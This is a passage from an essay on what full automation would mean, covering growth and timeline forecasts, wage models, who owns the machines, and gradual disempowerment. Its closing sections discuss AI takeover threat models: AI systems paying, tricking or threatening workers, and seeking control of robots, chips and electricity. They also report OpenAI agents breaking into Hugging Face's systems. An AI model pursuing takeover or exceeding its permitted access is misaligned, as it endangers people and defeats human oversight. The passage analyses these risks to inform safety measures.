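Economists also think it unlikely. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average. Davidson answers that few of them specialised in such long forecasts, and that the survey included only twentieth-century data, didn't mention AI and had no questions about unlikely outcomes. A low average also doesn't rule out explosive growth late in the century, since eighty years of 2 per cent growth followed by ten years at 30 per cent would still average less than 5 per cent.

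Others object that no part of the economy was growing explosively in 2021. That objection is weaker now, because the world's stock of AI computing power is growing far faster than 30 per cent a year. But one fast-growing industry is weak evidence about the rest of the economy, especially while people still build the data centres.

The remaining objections are that research gets harder and that a few human tasks could hold everything back. Jones and his colleagues have studied these two in the most detail. Davidson finds several of the objections partly convincing and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because the supply of researchers will probably grow more slowly.

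His report doesn't give a date for full automation, because his main arguments assume that machines can replace workers. But they do give a reason not to dismiss early dates merely because the economy has been growing steadily.

### How well such forecasts have done

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They still can't. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, from the same year, also failed. Two famous failures aren't a fair sample of old forecasts, but Simon predicted almost exactly the event in question, and he knew the field as well as anyone.

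Recent forecasting errors have often been too pessimistic about progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that the latest benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, was among the tasks they expected to take longest. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the prize problems. If the proof holds up, the researchers were too pessimistic by many years.

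Researchers also expected wiring a house to be automated late, and nothing humanoid robots have done so far suggests that they were too pessimistic. Simon was wrong about all work, but recent forecasters' mistakes have mostly been about tasks that AI can do on a computer and that are easy to score. The recent mistakes are a good reason to expect AI research to be automated earlier than surveys suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of mining and repair work.

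Forecasters also change their minds a lot. By 2021, according to Davidson, Cotra had estimated a 50 per cent chance by 2050 of AI that would make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. She now expects self-sufficient AI by about 2036, a different milestone that is hardly easier to reach. Researchers' predicted dates have also moved earlier since 2022, but that trend may not continue. In later surveys, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about that year.

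The way a survey asks for a date can change the answer by decades. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date combines both groups' answers.

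Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining the answers requires further choices. AI Impacts draws a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averages the curves. Suppose two researchers see a 70 per cent chance of full automation by 2060 and a third sees no chance. The average is 47 per cent, so the combined forecast would not reach 50 per cent until after 2060, even though two of the three individual forecasts reach it earlier. Taking the middle researcher's 50 per cent date instead would give a date before 2060.

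The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a report that, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, had presented 23 per cent as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had actually predicted that 23 per cent of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. An expert could be certain that progress will be rapid and also certain that most of the panel will choose a different description.

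### What the forecasts imply for 2100

Most of these forecasts were never meant to answer whether technology will need human labour in 2100, and several have no bearing on it.

| Forecast | Date or probability | What it implies about completion by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, text-based tasks | 88–97% success by 2030 | Nothing |
| Clark, AI research without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Nothing about production or maintenance |
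| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Nothing about production or maintenance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100 | AI could probably do the desk work in development; nothing about physical work |
| Cotra, self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by about 2036 | Likely, at least for the technology that AI needs |
| Lee, self-sufficient AI | 50% by about 2076; 10–20% never | Between 50 and 90%, for the technology that AI needs |
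| AI Impacts, every task | 50% by 2042 | Machines able to do all the work would probably be possible |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 50% by 2098 | About an even chance that such machines would be possible |
| Roodman, infinite output | About 2047 | Nothing directly, since workers aren't in the model |
| Davidson, growth above 30% a year | "Plausible" by 2100 | Nothing directly, since his main arguments assume that machines can replace workers |

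The two AI Impacts dates are for when somebody could build the machines, so completion would also have to wait until enough of them existed. If that took the 10 to 20 years that Lee expects for robots, completion would come between 2052 and 2062 based on the date for every task, or between 2108 and 2118 based on the date for every occupation, even without a ban or a pause. Researchers' answers to two nearly identical questions therefore put completion on opposite sides of 2100.

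Completion could also come before either milestone, since both require machines to be better and cheaper than people, and not merely adequate.

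## What it would change for income, power and safety

Most people live on wages, their own or those of someone who supports them. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and today's AI depends on people for its electricity and chips. If technology stopped needing human labour, all of these dependencies would change, though not necessarily at the same time or for the worse.

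### When wages rise and when they fall

Robots that could do every job wouldn't necessarily make workers poorer. Trammell and Korinek compare the robots' arrival to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the locals, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for everybody. If they have a different mix, each group can concentrate on what it does relatively well. The locals' total pay then rises, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may earn less.

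In the simplest case, machines replace workers perfectly, and

output = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines, A is what each machine produces, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. In a competitive market, a worker earns B no matter how many machines there are. Suppose there are 100 workers, and each worker and each machine produces $50,000 worth of goods a year.

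| Machines | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $7.5 million | $50,000 | 67% |
| 500 | $30 million | $50,000 | 17% |
| 5,000 | $255 million | $50,000 | 2% |

No worker earns less than before, but labour's share of income has fallen from two-thirds to one-fiftieth, and it would approach zero if the number of machines kept growing.

Wages rise if machines are close but not perfect substitutes for workers. Each machine then makes workers slightly more productive, and the number of machines grows rapidly. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because income from machines grows even faster than wages.

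Wages can fall if robots draw investment away from workers. A carpenter with a workshop produces more than one with a hammer, but if robots are profitable enough, investors will buy robots instead of workshops. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, this leads to

wage growth = improvement in workers' technology − α ÷ (1 − α) × improvement in robots

where α is equipment's share of income in the part of the economy that employs people. Suppose α is one third and robots get 10 per cent better each year. If the technology that helps workers improves at its historical 2 per cent, wages fall by 3 per cent a year and halve in about 23 years.

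A shortage of land and other natural resources could also lower wages. As robots multiply on the same land, each additional worker, human or robotic, adds less to output. If robots were perfect replacements for people, wages would fall towards zero. However, natural resources currently earn less than 5 per cent of income. At 5 per cent, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages would still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines was 20 or more, which would mean that robots could replace people almost perfectly.

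### Restrepo's guarantee

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more reassuring about workers as a group. In his model, computers can do all work at some cost, and workers earn at most what it would cost to replace them with computing power. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income falls to zero. But total wages can't fall below what they were before AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as much there as they used to.

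This argument works only if workers can bring everything they need into the zone. If they need land or machinery, they have to outbid the owners of robots for it. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails if other scarce resources matter, but he points out that the combined income from wages and those resources would still rise. A worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

Restrepo's guarantee also compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power. It is unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian argue in *Discussion* (2025), a reply to Restrepo. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job.

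Labour's share of income would probably take years to collapse, because at first there would be too few chips to replace everybody. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, if each needed only as much computing power as a human brain. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, AI workers would become as numerous as people in about eight years. The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, so the wait could be much shorter or longer.

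Machines can also be too expensive to use long after they become possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks that computers could already do. The study estimated that hiring people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

How wages change on the way to full automation depends on what is holding automation back. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a job could disappear soon after someone works out how. Workers in jobs that machines still couldn't do would earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly. In a simulation that Trammell and Korinek describe, wages rise for a while, fall before automation is complete and then stay low. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that automation won't hurt workers later.

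### Jobs that depend on being human

Some economists doubt that the labour share would fall to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which machines can never do one essential physical task. In its main case, if physical work accounts for 30 per cent of the value of output, the labour share settles at 30 per cent. That economy still needs human labour, so the result doesn't contradict what Restrepo says about full automation.

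*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes his conclusion more directly. It argues that people will still have to decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for them. Machines might learn to do much of the checking, as they already do for some mathematical proofs. But liability could still keep engineers in paid work if the law required one of them to sign off every bridge.

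Customers could have the same effect as the law. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) discusses services that people value partly because a person provides them, such as a concert or a football match. Even a mild taste for such services could keep the labour share high. In the essay's example,

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can bring up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services only 1. But people pay for one more unit of something according to how much satisfaction that unit adds. Once they have plenty of machine-made goods, another one adds almost nothing. If the amount of human services stays at 1, spending divides as follows:

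| Amount of machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In such a world, nearly everyone with a job would be a performer, a carer or something similar, and technology wouldn't depend on their work.

Forethought nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero in the long run. One reason is that other things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, would also stay scarce. People and governments would also keep spending on contests where the aim is to have more than a rival. For example, if every country doubled its drones, none would be safer and each would still want more.

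Customers' time is also scarce, and a human service takes up hours they could spend on something else. Many people would pay not to sit through a mediocre film, and they might feel the same about a concert by human performers if machines provided far better entertainment.

The essay's most important objection is that machines would produce new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra income on songs, but people went on to invent cars and smartphones. The original Coca-Cola's share of the American fizzy drinks market fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because companies kept inventing alternatives.

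Recent American history fits this pattern. According to research cited by Forethought, richer people spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services. Yet labour's share of income has fallen as the country has become richer, because companies have found more uses for machines. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation now amount to less than 0.6 per cent of American GDP, so income from human performance would have to grow enormously to replace ordinary wages.

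This is a good case against expecting human services to take over the economy, but weaker evidence that demand for them will disappear. Few people have ever been able to choose between a human nurse and an equally good machine, so nobody knows how much extra people would pay for the human. Trammell and Korinek point out that motor vehicles and motorboats replaced horses and sailboats for most purposes, but total spending on horses and sailboats hasn't approached zero. A small labour share of a vast economy could still pay many people well, or it could go mostly to a few famous singers and athletes.

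### Who owns the machines

If wages are only a small part of income, what people can afford depends mainly on who owns the machines and how governments tax them. In the last row of the wage example, the 5,000 machines earn $250 million a year. If the 100 workers own them equally, each receives $2.5 million a year on top of a $50,000 wage, but if one outsider owns them all, the workers have only their wages.

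A 2 per cent tax on the machines' earnings would then raise $5 million, enough to double every worker's income. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes a similar solution, in which workers receive "a small sliver" of the rapidly growing output. Restrepo mentions that governments could share the gains by paying everyone a universal income, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

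Sharing out the machines once might not keep wealth evenly spread. Suppose two neighbours each own one machine, and reinvesting all of the output doubles an owner's machines every year. After ten years, a neighbour who reinvests everything has 1,024 machines, while one who spends everything still has one. Forethought expects wealth to become concentrated in this way among people who prefer owning more to consuming more. Taxes could slow this down, but investors might then build their machines in another country.

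Making everybody richer would be technically easy, because a small fraction of such a large output would be enough. It would be harder to ensure that those with the power to share it had any reason to. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become rich enough to have overwhelming political power. They could then use it to block the transfers that other people had come to depend on.

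### Why governments have needed people

Companies and governments have depended on people, so they have had practical reasons to look after them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence has protected people at least as much as their formal rights have. As AI takes over their roles, people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI tried to seize power.

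Governments have needed people in several ways. Taxing people's earnings gave them an interest in a productive population. They wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers, which encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. They have also relied on officials and police officers, who can refuse an order. Even a dictator has to keep the loyalty of the security forces, whose members have families among the people they are supposed to control.

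AI could weaken all of these constraints. A government that taxed AI companies would have less to lose if its citizens were badly educated or unhappy. Automated police wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might not understand the rules well enough to challenge them.

Consumers now account for about 70 per cent of American spending, so most companies have to make things that people want. If people's share of income shrank, companies would increasingly serve other customers, including AI systems that buy things themselves. AI could also compete with people for land and energy. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

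People could lose power to AI without anyone planning it. A company that required human approval for every decision could lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept a human army could fall behind its rivals. Governments have murdered and starved their own people, but those that failed to meet basic human needs tended to collapse eventually because they depended on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this limit on governments by replacing that labour.

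### The comparison with oil states

Binder makes a similar argument by comparing automated economies with countries that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who get their money from oil instead of taxpayers can ignore their people, and often do. If machines produced everything, any government could be in the same position. He also notes that people used horses for farm work and cavalry, but stopped keeping most of them for those purposes once engines could do the work.

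He also sees a danger between countries. Military power has long depended on industry, which has depended on workers. With full automation, a country with few people but many factories could have a stronger army than a much more populous one. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would give a country four times the production of its rival.

The comparison with oil is too mild in that oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers. But it may be too pessimistic about control, because a government can easily control a handful of oil fields, while machines could belong to millions of people, and taxing them would still require some cooperation. Oil money also doesn't have to destroy democracy, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields and has remained one. But Norway has always needed its workers, so its example can't show how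 well democratic institutions would survive if it no longer did.

### Votes, property and resistance

People have some power that doesn't come from their work. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, but in many democracies they receive substantial pensions, partly because they vote. Shareholders and landlords can live comfortably without working because courts protect their property. If voting and property rights held, people could keep their influence and income after machines took over all the necessary work.

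Retired people, however, live among workers who hope to retire, and a government that stopped paying pensions would face opposition from those workers. Property rights also need someone to enforce them. If machines replaced human police and judges, votes and property would protect people only as long as whoever controlled the machines had to respect elections and court rulings.

Trying to solve the income problem could make the power problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lived on payments from the state, the state would have economic power over them, instead of the other way round. People would probably be less exposed to that power if they lived on income from machines they owned, though they would still rely on the government to protect their ownership.

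In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out how people would react. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence could lead to another, but hardly any that would push in the opposite direction. Jedlička thinks that people would notice what was happening, disagree about what it meant, form movements and fight back. The most serious upheavals might even come before the technology, because people expect it. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, people's fear of losing their place could cause a crisis while employers still needed them.

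This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a less convincing reason to think resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. In addition, strikes work because employers need the strikers, so protesters would have the most leverage before automation was complete.

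Most people could lose the political leverage their labour gives them long before automation is complete. If the economy needed only 500 specialists in chip plants, a government would have a practical reason to keep only those 500 people happy. People's political power depends on how many of them the economy needs and how easily it could replace them. That makes it important to settle who owns the machines, and who commands an automated police force, while governments still need most of the population.

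### Dependence on people as a safeguard

AI that can't survive without people has a reason not to kill them all. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI systems would destroy themselves if they wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient, which is one reason she tries to forecast self-sufficient AI.

An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI wants to survive and understands what it depends on. An AI that cared only about finishing some task might not mind shutting down afterwards, and one that overestimated its robots could kill everyone and then stop working itself. A person could also use AI to make a weapon capable of killing everyone, even if the AI couldn't survive without people. AI could therefore contribute to human extinction without being self-sufficient, although it would need to be self-sufficient to keep running afterwards.

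People could lose control long before technology stops needing their labour. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Slave owners also depended on the people they controlled. The AI systems could pay, trick or threaten workers into keeping the power stations running, and people might help them become self-sufficient without realising it.

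While technology depends on human labour, people have a chance to intervene. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were running on computers that people owned, maintained and could switch off, though this didn't prevent the break-in. Intervention works only if someone notices the problem in time and the workers who could cut the power are able and willing to do it.

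Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. She suggests asking how a hostile AI would try to become self-sufficient, because this could help people know what to watch for. For example, such an AI might try to gain control of robots, chip production or electricity supplies. But honest companies would also be automating these industries for profit, so it could be hard to tell an AI's preparations from ordinary business.

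The way automation proceeds would affect how much warning people get. Trammell and Korinek note that if AI automated only research, its abilities could grow very quickly while economic statistics hardly changed. Automating factories would be easier to see, but it would give AI more ways to act in the physical world without human help. Both would bring AI closer to self-sufficiency, and automating factories would also replace most of the workers who could refuse to cooperate.

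### Health, leisure and material wealth

The same changes could make people far better off than they have ever been. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation. Machines that could build weapons could just as well build houses and hospitals, so he expects the main obstacles to be political.

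Medical care could improve in quality as well as quantity. Restrepo imagines an AI that devotes vast computing power to diagnosing and treating a single patient. He doubts many parents would refuse it for a sick child just because it lacked the human touch. Good care is scarce today partly because training a good doctor takes many years, but a company could make as many copies of a good AI doctor as it had chips to run.

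In Restrepo's model, automated research also prevents the stagnation that Jones expects from a shrinking population, so people could have fewer children without slowing progress for later generations.

Nobody would have to do dangerous or tedious work to earn a living if they had another source of income. It is less certain that people would be happier. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after full automation nobody would miss their work. Thompson and colleagues add that as people become richer, some look to work for creativity and learning. Those people could still paint, garden or study mathematics, but they would have to find it satisfying without knowing that anyone depended on the result.

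Delaying full automation would mean more people dying of diseases that automated research might have cured. But some of the losses that full automation could cause are much harder to undo than a delay. As long as people keep political power, they can correct an unfair distribution of wealth later. If they lose that power to a small group or to AI, they may never get it back, and nobody could reverse human extinction.
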